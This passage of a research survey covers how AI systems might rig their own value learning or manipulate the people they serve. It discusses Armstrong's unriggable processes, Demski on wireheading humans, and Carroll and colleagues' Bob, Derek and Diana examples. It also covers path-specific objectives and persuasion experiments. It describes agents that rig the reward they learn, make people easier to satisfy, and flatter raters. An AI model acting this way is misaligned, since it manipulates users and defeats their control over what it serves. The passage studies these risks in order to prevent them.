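To describe the problem in general, they start with the agent's history, the complete record of its actions and observations. A learning process ρ maps each complete history *h* to a probability distribution over reward functions, P(*R* | *h*, ρ). This definition is deliberately broad, and even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it. In the child's case, a history is one question and one answer, and the process gives the recommended career a probability of 1.

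A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, cannot shift the reward function it expects to end up with. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the sum

Σ P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*), taken over all complete histories,

is the same for every policy π, and stays independent of the policy from any point in the history onwards. This is Armstrong's earlier conservation rule, applied to reward functions.

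A learning process is uninfluenceable if learning consists of finding out facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule η that assigns reward functions to possible environments. The agent then only has to work out which environment μ it is in:

P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*), taken over all environments.

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not what there is to find.

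Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Yes | Yes |

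If the parents' answers are independent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either of them, so choosing whom to ask doesn't shift the average. But there is a one-in-four chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The right career then depends on which parent the child asks, so there is no fact about it for the child to discover. If the parents agree, the right career is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them.

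### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't change what it expects to learn about a fixed fact by changing how it investigates. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. Constructing the counterpart may require adding environments that the original designers never considered.

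Some of these environments are very strange. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong (2021) imagines a ghost who has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Each answer is as likely as it would be with two independent parents, but the answer now depends only on the ghost's opinion.

He uses the ghost to show why an unriggable process is fragile unless it is also uninfluenceable. If the parents answer independently, the process stays unriggable only while the child thinks both are equally likely to say "banker". Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, and it raises her probability of saying "banker" to 80% while the father's stays at 50%. Asking her now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the child can rig the result by choosing her. The ghost's diary would change the child's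 expectations of both parents equally. A capable AI is likely to find a lot of evidence like the mother's diary, so developers should prefer uninfluenceable processes.

An unriggable process can also produce perverse behaviour without any new information. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

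Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for an unriggable process never makes the child's worst mistake, which is to sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process doesn't always lead to this sacrifice, but they show that it would if the original reward functions were replaced with certain others and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The guarantee for unriggable processes holds for any reward functions, so developers could rely on it before knowing which values the agent will learn.

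### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that was written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was in the envelope then, so the process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. Designers can fix this by telling it to maximise the reward that *would* have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on. It can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

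In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the agent tries to maximize the reward function that the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy.

The researchers tried this on a simulated robot in a grid of twelve squares. The robot starts next to some money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The robot loses 0.1 reward each turn. The standard robot adopts the career recommended by the parent it reaches first, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. The default policy is to go to the mother, so the counterfactual robot treats whatever she would say as correct. The table shows each robot's best policy and the reward it earns, taking the mother's answer as correct.

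| Robot's belief about the answers | Standard robot | Reward | Counterfactual robot | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |
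| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot walks to the mother to hear something it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears it. In the second, it avoids learning because the money counts for half of 10 while it stays undecided, giving it an expected reward of 4.9. It does this even though it could predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer, and does badly whenever the parents disagree. These simulations illustrate the theorems in a world built for that purpose, so they are not evidence of how often real systems behave this way.

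Under this remedy, Alice's assistant would aim at what she would have wanted at the end of the year if nobody had switched it on. Soothing her would no longer make that target easier to reach. But the burger chain's advertising would still have shaped those wants, so the designers face the same choice of baseline as in Harms's measure and Kanwal and Tran's model.

### Steering the learning and manipulating the person

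Harms's measure penalises an AI for changing Alice, whereas the counterfactual remedy protects only the target. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's 2020 summary of the paper, raises an objection to the paper that depends on this difference. The commenter imagines a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The designers fix the function from the start, so the agent cannot change it and the process is unriggable. But the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling.

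The process is also uninfluenceable, since the same reward function applies in every environment. So an agent that can't steer its own learning may still manipulate people if the reward function it learns favours doing so. If Alice would have put her health first, an assistant using the counterfactual remedy might terrify her into eating vegetables. It would refrain only if its reward function also included what she thinks of being terrified.

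The commenter would add further constraints, using models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. Designers could then remove the agent's incentive to influence that state of mind. But they would still have to distinguish explanation from manipulation when deciding which effects to allow.

Armstrong and colleagues have therefore defined something narrower than manipulation. Their definition of what it means for an AI to steer its own learning makes no reference to human values, but it does not cover the cases of the drugged teacher and the terrified Alice.

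### Who chooses the facts

Protecting the learning process also doesn't ensure that an AI learns the right thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong writes that "how to learn" precedes "what to learn". He first asks whether an AI is learning about anything in the outside world, then whether it is learning about the right things. As with the poker player, we can't determine what anyone wants from observable facts alone, so somebody has to choose a rule that connects the two.

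Armstrong's example uses the two guards from the traditional riddle, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out from them whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as final, Armstrong counts this as proper learning, even though the guard may well be the liar. If it instead investigates until it is certain which guard is honest, and only then asks, it can exploit the process, although this approach sounds more sensible. Suppose it is almost certain that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", but death would be easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, or take control of the red guard and make him say "death".

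The process that the AI can't steer may therefore be worse at finding out what people want. A coin tossed and locked in a safe before the AI was switched on would also be an uninfluenceable source of values. To choose a better source, the designers have to determine Alice's values, which means deciding whether to use her September instruction, her answers on a good day, or what she would say after long reflection.

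Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must work out a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". Researchers can prove theorems about steering while knowing nothing about human values, so they can study steering first, as a separate problem. But to apply the theorems to Alice's assistant, developers would have to commit to an account of what counts as evidence of what she wants, and give up much of their ability to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues raise the possibility of compromise processes that are almost unriggable and easier to specify and change.

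The designers may also find that no suitable fact exists. In an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong required that the outcome of learning depend only on some outside fact that the agent doesn't control. Commenters disagreed about whether human values are such a fact. One argued that they are, because they are already implicit in the brain's algorithm. This commenter asked why anyone should care now about the result of a long process of reflection if values appeared only at the end of it.

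Another commenter distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time and staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. Many narrow values plausibly exist before an AI starts learning. Ambitious values aren't yet detailed enough to act on, so someone would have to construct them through a trusted process of reflection. The commenter saw little point in an AI learning values from such a process, since people could just as easily use the process to decide directly what the AI should do. If this is right, uninfluenceable learning suits an assistant that orders Alice's lunch better than an AI that plans the distant future.

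### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

Even when people have settled wants, learning them may not tell an AI what to do once it can change them. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong points out that many versions of the goal "satisfy human preferences" are equivalent if the AI cannot influence those preferences, but very different if it can.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the assistant scores 8 for serving Alice's health if she wants health, or 6 for serving her comfort if she wants comfort. A second version of its goal adds 5 points whenever she wants comfort. If the assistant can't change what she wants, the extra points don't affect its behaviour, and it serves whichever she wants under both versions. But if it can change her, it scores more under the first version by making her care only about health (8 points instead of 6), and more under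 the second by making her care only about comfort (11 instead of 8). Armstrong calls a person altered in this way an engineered fanatic.

While the assistant was unable to change Alice, developers could not tell from its behaviour which version it had, however long they watched. Learning more about what she wants now would not help them choose between the versions either, unless they also learned whether and how she wants her wants to change.

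Armstrong hoped to use this sensitivity to test for manipulation. He suggested that in an honest learning process, the values people end up with shouldn't depend heavily on the details of the AI's goal. Here, a small change to the scoring determines which kind of fanatic the assistant turns Alice into, so the test would reveal the problem without anyone having to specify which values are good.

But Armstrong then noticed that the AI might instead turn people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. An AI would have reason to do this under many different goals, so the result would no longer depend on the details. A thoroughly manipulated Alice would pass the test, so he concluded that the idea fails.

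### Manipulation as human wireheading

Demski (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Pointers Problem* about what learning leaves unsolved. He divides the task of directing an AI towards human values into several problems. People can't fully evaluate their options, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate them better. Developers can't write out all human values, so they need a short instruction that leads the AI to learn them. Human behaviour is compatible with many different values. And the AI may not share the concepts that people use to express what they want. For example, people may want to eliminate depression, while the AI's model contains only linked symptoms and nothing that corresponds to depression itself.

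Demski argues that even if developers solved how to learn values and translate them into the AI's concepts, wireheading and manipulation of humans would remain problems. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes wireheading as an agent shortcutting its reward sensor to get the maximum reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward when its camera shows a clean floor could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

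Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. It arises in agents that predict how much reward they will receive and try to increase it. Designers can avoid it by having the agent evaluate each plan with its current utility function. An agent whose function values clean floors then gains nothing by taping a photograph over its camera, because that doesn't clean the floor.

The hard problem is that an AI may wirehead people by making their values easier to satisfy. Having the AI judge plans by its present utility function doesn't prevent this if that function rewards giving people whatever they want. *Value learners & wireheading* offers a simple check for this incentive, which is whether the AI would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. If it would, the design is faulty even if no such button exists. Alice's soothing assistant fails the check because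 it gets its highest score by rewriting her worries.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) describes one way around the hard problem, which is to build an agent that seeks human approval for each action instead of planning to maximise approval overall. Developers then have to trust the agent's model of what people would approve of. The agent might also struggle to compete with systems that plan ahead.

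Demski says the hard problem arises when a system has to act while still uncertain about human values. This gives some support to the view that manipulation is a minor part of working out what humans want, because a system that had finished learning would have no learning left to steer. But this holds only if the system finishes learning before it begins to act, and only if it learns a fixed standard rather than an instruction to provide whatever Alice wants at the time.

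He also considers a very hard problem, in which designers assume the AI will always be able to manipulate people. The best proposal he has seen, which he thinks comes from Armstrong, is to remove the manipulative causal pathways from the AI's model before it decides. Alice's assistant would then plan as if nothing it said could manipulate her, so it would have no reason to try.

Demski doesn't know how anyone would identify the manipulative pathways, and the attempts to define manipulation failed because of the same difficulty. The proposal has other faults. If people adopt whatever values the AI suggests, removing the pathways leaves the AI serving a mixture of everything it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it thought each suggestion was. The AI would also plan using false predictions. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same message and are equally easy to sway,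 but the designers have forbidden the AI to manipulate Sally and not Ben. The AI will expect the message to change Ben but not Sally, and its plans may make no sense when both change.

Designers could instead tell the AI to serve people as they are at each moment, or as they were when it was switched on. Demski treats both as compromises. An AI that serves people as they are at each moment will change its goals whenever they change their minds, while one that serves their earlier selves might manipulate their later selves or stop them from shutting it down.

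## Choosing which preferences count when preferences change

When a person's wants change, an AI could serve the wants they have at each moment or the wants they had when it was switched on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which wants should count, including these two. The usual model of sequential decisions does not include changes in what a person wants, so they had to build one in which an AI's actions can cause them.

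### A model in which wants can change

In the usual model, called a Markov decision process, an AI observes the state of the world, acts, and earns a reward that depends on its action and on the states before and after it. One fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*θ. The AI's actions can change the person as well as the world, so the model needs a probability

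T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

that action *a*, taken in state *s* with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to the new state *s*′ and the new cognitive state θ′.

Even if we count the person's mind as part of the world and keep one reward function, someone still has to decide whether to score a step by what the person wanted before it, after it or at some other time. Alice gave her year of fast food a 1 in September and a 9 after the soothing, and this approach doesn't determine which rating to use.

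As before, an AI influences a person if the person develops differently than they would have had the AI done nothing. In the model, this means the AI changes the probability of at least one sequence of cognitive states, so side effects count even if they don't serve the AI's objective. An objective creates an influence incentive only if every optimal policy for it influences the person. Inaction is hard to define for some systems, such as a news feed, which has to show something. Researchers who study feeds have used a newest-first feed, random recommendations or no platform at all to represent inaction.

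A decision problem is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function that the AI could bring about in the person. The AI can follow a policy that is best according to all of them, but if there isn't one, someone has to decide which reward functions should count.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every one of these reward functions and exactly how its actions change which one the person has. No real system knows this much, but under this assumption the difficulties that remain can't come from ignorance about what the person wants at any given time.

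### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he currently wants the AI not to show them to him even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if the AI shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If it then stops, he returns to his original outlook.

| | Bob's original rating | Rating by Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
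|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| AI shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob thinks the AI should never influence him, and the changed Bob thinks it always should, which makes the problem normatively ambiguous. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as they occur, its best course depends on its horizon, the number of steps it counts, because the original Bob rates the first act of influence at −100 but the changed Bob rates every later one at 100.

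| Horizon | Total for influencing Bob at every step | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Influencing him lowers its reward by 110 on the first step and raises it by 90 on each later step, so influence increases the total reward once the horizon exceeds 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2 steps. A stronger objection from Bob would only raise this threshold. If he rated the first act at −1,000, the AI would still influence him once its horizon reached 13 steps.

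A defender of this scoring method might reply that Bob's number must be wrong, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, he should object more strongly the longer it would last. Carroll and colleagues answer that the changed Bob could then raise his ratings in return, and neither self would ever have a reason to stop. Adding their ratings also assumes that both selves use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

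In a second example, the person's selves before and after influence agree on what the AI should do. At first, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, the person rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, so the right action isn't ambiguous. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximizes the total will therefore act against what both selves want, because the influenced self rates both actions higher.

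This example bears on whether the two problems need separate solutions. Developers could know exactly what this person wants, with no doubt about which self to trust, and still build a system that manipulates them. However, the system would do so because it was built to collect ratings. A system that acted on the preference the two selves share would leave the person alone, which fits the view that manipulation is a minor part of getting values right.

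### Eight rules

The eight rules differ in whose reward function scores each step, and in which policies they allow.

| Rule | What the AI aims for | Reason for the rule | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total, with each step scored by the person as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
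| Final reward | The highest total, with every step scored by the person as they end up | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The highest total, with every step scored by the person as they began | The AI can't gain by changing the scorer | Can hold people to old wants, and can still change them |
| Natural-shift reward | The highest total, with each step scored by the person as they would have been by then without the AI | Allows people to develop | Gives no credit for helping people develop further, and can still change them |
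| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time total that leaves the person's wants developing as they would have anyway | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the next step only | The AI can't plan to profit from future wants | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI plans badly |
| Privileged reward | The highest total, scored throughout by one chosen reward function | If one set of wants is the right one, the AI should serve it | Someone must choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
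| Pareto-efficient unanimity | A policy that every reachable self likes at least as well as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without loss to another | No self is worse off because the AI exists | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. The AI influences Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob would rate that step at 100 after being influenced but at 10 if the AI did nothing.

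Initial reward protects Bob if the AI learns his wants before he has seen any conspiracy theories. If it learns them afterwards, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his wants every month might not help, because the AI would keep him wanting conspiracy theories and he would give the same answers each time. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its goal from a patient who endorsed his own unhealthy habits of thought might keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

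Some existing training methods resemble these rules, though the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The model can then score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. If a whole answer counts as one step, the same method looks more like myopic reward. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward in which an idealised self does the scoring.

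Two papers on personalised assistants treat the person's current preference as the one that counts. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants keep track of users' preferences as they change over many conversations. It uses artificially generated users, with a life event that explains each change, so the current preference is known. An assistant that chooses the response suited to the old preference gets the question wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that records a user's preferences and revises entries that have gone out of date, such as a favourite drink.

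This is sensible for drinks, because hardly anyone wants an assistant to keep ordering last year's favourite. It would be a poor test for Alice's assistant, because sticking to her September instruction would count as following an outdated preference whether the winter or the assistant had changed her mind. *HorizonBench* attributes every change to a life event, so its scores don't show how an assistant should treat a change it caused itself.

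### The reluctant poet

An AI scored by a person's initial wants can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step of that life at −10.

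An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. His mind changes because he lives the life he initially ranked highest, not because the assistant aims to change it. However low Derek rates his new life, even at −1,000, the assistant keeps acting on preferences he no longer has.

The next table shows which rules would lead an assistant to influence Bob and Derek, assuming both start with their original outlook and the assistant has at least three steps.

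| Rule | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged, favouring the original self | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
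| Privileged, favouring the changed self | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Unanimity | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should leave both men alone, though they accept that readers may disagree. Derek's case is debatable because many people value having written a book they were miserable writing, and a friend who talked Derek out of his greatest ambition because it would make him unhappy might deserve some blame too.

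Whatever the right verdict, the example shows that picking a reward function doesn't by itself stop an AI from changing the person it serves. This counts against the view that manipulation would largely disappear once developers had worked out what people want, if "what people want" means a ranking of outcomes such as being a poet. A fuller account of Derek's wants would include how he feels about someone urging him into a life he will hate, and an AI serving that account might leave him alone. The model can't represent such wants directly, because its reward functions score actions and their results in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to score these changes too.

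### When every self must agree

Only the constrained rule and the unanimity rule leave both men alone. The constrained rule does so by forbidding all influence, including teaching and therapy, while the unanimity rule still permits influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome.

In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. After taking up either career, Taylor would think it was the best choice. But the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is the worst result. The rule therefore allows the AI to encourage either career and to choose between them arbitrarily.

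The rule has a precedent in the ethics of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge might produce that approval by changing the person's preferences, and suggested asking for approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues extend this to every version of the person the AI could produce over any number of steps.

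Their extension gives a veto to every reachable self, including ones that only manipulation could produce. Suppose Bob asks for help checking the sources of news stories. The original Bob would welcome the help. But if the AI could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who hates fact-checking, that possible Bob can veto it, even though he doesn't exist and the AI doesn't intend to create him. An AI that can change people in more ways must satisfy more selves, so a very persuasive AI might be allowed to do almost nothing. Designers could disregard selves that only manipulation could produce, but they would first need to know what manipulation is.

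Selves that nobody manipulated can also block help. Kanwal and Tran, whose own model builds on this one, note that public health services deliberately try to change people's preference for smoking, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation helped to form it. A smoker who wanted to keep smoking could veto an assistant that tried to change that preference. The rule avoids deciding which preferences are distorted, but it often favours leaving people as they are.

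### Why changing the horizon is not enough

Bob was safe when the AI had a horizon of one or two steps, which suggests giving AI systems short planning horizons. This helps in two ways. An AI that plans over five steps can't learn a scheme that takes ten. And where influence brings losses before gains, as with Bob, a short horizon leaves too little time for the gains to make up for the losses.

Long horizons carry a corresponding risk. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's case for problems with two reward functions and a change that the AI can't reverse. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a real-time AI with a long enough horizon will cause the change, however low the ratings are at first.

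But short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait wins an immediate click but leaves readers disillusioned with the site and less receptive to later recommendations. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show it anyway, while one that optimizes over the coming months may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Lengthening the horizon might introduce a new problem, since a system that plans over months could learn to get more clicks by making its users addicted.

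There may not even be a safe length in between. In one artificial example, influence earns a reward of 1 at every step, while inaction earns 0.5 at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Over one, two, three and four steps, influence totals 1, 2, 3 and 4, and inaction totals 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. An AI that maximizes total reward therefore chooses influence when the number of steps is odd and inaction when it is even. Real systems are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows that neither longer nor shorter is always safer.

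Engineers may also misjudge how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, including any later videos. The system still looks short-sighted, because it picked one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a predictor on the behaviour of its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system will come to choose as a long-term planner would. They add that real recommenders are messier, and that nobody has yet studied how much this limits their influence.

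### Removing the incentive through chosen causal paths

Another approach looks at how the AI earns its reward rather than ranking a person's selves. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if, like a person's political beliefs, it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. They want an AI to have no incentive to control the delicate part, so that nobody has to specify which beliefs or preferences are desirable.

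Their method separates the routes by which an action can lead to reward. A recommender might earn a click by finding an article that fits the user's existing preferences or by changing those preferences. For each possible action, the designers have the AI calculate the reward it would get if the user's preferences developed as they would have under some default action. The AI still gets credit for finding a suitable article, but no longer for changing the user's preferences.

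They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent shoves the person into a river and takes the short way. The new method treats the person's position as delicate, so the agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Shoving the person then gains it nothing, so it goes the long way round.

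The agent does adapt to changes it didn't seek. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. In another test, an agent that makes a random move 10% of the time sometimes shoves the person by accident and then takes the clear path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. An assistant built this way wouldn't set out to make Alice love fast food. But if its remarks happened to have that effect, it could treat her new taste as a fact and order fast food for her.

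The similar proposal that Demski described did not specify which causal pathways were manipulative. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the question by cutting every pathway that runs from the AI through the delicate part to its reward. As a result, an AI tutor or therapist built this way would get no reward for improving anyone's preferences. They also show that several earlier proposals, including Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual remedy, fit the same pattern.

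The default raises familiar difficulties. If the default is inaction, the AI judges everything by the original Bob's preferences and leaves him alone. It also judges everything by the ambitious Derek's preferences, so it makes him a poet. Carroll and colleagues therefore class the method as a form of natural-shift reward. When the AI acts over several steps, designers also can't generally measure the required effects by experiment, so they need a simulation of the person or further assumptions about how the person would have developed.

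Removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences also doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in any topic the system showed them, and those who received good recommendations came back more often. Over 100 runs, users' preferences still drifted under the new method, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the system recommended articles at random, because exposure alone changed what these users liked.

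Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that an AI that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. They add that this could fail if the articles that most interest people with certain views are also the ones that would radicalise them. An accurate recommender would then radicalise those users without any incentive to do so.

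This is good evidence that part of the manipulation problem is separate by definition. To remove the incentive to manipulate, designers need to know that preferences are delicate, but they don't need to know which preferences are good. The separation is less complete when they ask whether the result is safe, because a stable system is one whose side effects are unlikely to be bad, and someone has to say which effects are bad. The researchers in the recommender experiment had no correct score for judging the remaining drift because they didn't know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

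### The same mathematics with a different story

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic, and then she rates nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. If the trainer stops nudging her, she becomes tired again.

Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, and so are the transitions between states. A real-time AI with three steps will therefore nudge Diana, just as it converts Bob. But many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would want it to get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues are less sure, since Diana may be entitled to a quiet evening. They claim only that if the AI should act differently in the two cases, no rule based only on ratings and transitions can get both right.

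This argument applies to any definition of manipulation based only on how a person's wants change and how that person rates the results. Harms's measure, which compares two forecasts of a person's values, has to treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues' own definition of influence does too, which is why they don't offer it as a definition of manipulation.

The argument leaves open whether manipulation can be defined without reference to human values. Someone could reply that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on this incompleteness, but answer that designers will rarely include everything relevant. Whether the definition needs human values then depends largely on what is missing. The model might omit a judgement about values, such as that exercise is good for Diana and conspiracy theories are bad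 for Bob, or a fact about the method, such as that the trainer's reminders are true and the conspiracy theories are false.

Changing the stories helps to tell these apart. If the trainer got Diana off the couch by inventing an alarming blood test, many people would now object, although exercise would be as good for her as before. If Bob learned about a real conspiracy from authentic documents that he had preferred not to read, it would seem wrong to call that manipulation, even though his ratings would change just as they did in the original example. In these versions, the judgment depends on the method of influence, which fits the view that manipulation can be defined on its own.

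But the method doesn't explain everything. Suppose the trainer never lies and just sends Diana a cheerful message every ten minutes until she gets up. If a betting company used equally truthful messages to get her gambling, and she came to enjoy it just as much, most people would judge the company more harshly. The difference between exercise and gambling has to matter, so the two cases support the view that the definition of manipulation depends on values.

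The model also gives some support to the view that the question of manipulation has to be settled first. Bob's two reward functions are fully known, but they don't determine what the AI should do. The most natural reason to ignore Bob's changed preferences is that he has them only because the AI exposed him to conspiracy theories, so judging that influence seems to settle which of his preferences count. But this doesn't hold for every such choice. If the weather made Diana tired or energetic, an AI would face the same two sets of ratings and have to decide which to follow, with no AI influence to judge.

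Those who regard manipulation as a minor part of determining values can point to the privileged-reward rule. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to the rule if designers can find a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that designers will find one for an assistant that meets many kinds of people and situations. It would have to spare Bob, and perhaps Derek, while getting Diana up on the right evenings. Designers would have to decide which influence is acceptable in all these cases before they could write it, so calling manipulation a minor part understates the work involved.

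Some of that work can begin before anyone has written such a function. In the example where both selves preferred inaction, developers could see that the AI was behaving badly without having to choose between the selves. A test that flags any policy that every known self ranks below inaction would catch that AI. It would miss the AI that converts Bob, because the changed Bob approves.

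## How manipulation is measured and regulated without settling what people want

Researchers who test AI systems on people and lawmakers who regulate those systems can't wait for a definition that gives the right answer for Alice, Bob and Diana. They use something observable as a proxy for manipulation, such as a change in a person's answers or a tactic on a list. If they could use one of these proxies to identify objectionable influence without judging what is good for the person, that would be practical evidence that the two problems can be handled separately.

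The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. It lists influence and manipulation as malicious uses of AI, and classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, along with effects on jobs. Alice's soothing assistant fits the systemic category, if either, because nobody meant her any harm. Most of the experiments since then concern malicious use.

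### How far people's opinions move

The simplest measure is how much people change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used it to compare AI systems with human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured each effect against a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

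| Human persuaders | Change they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
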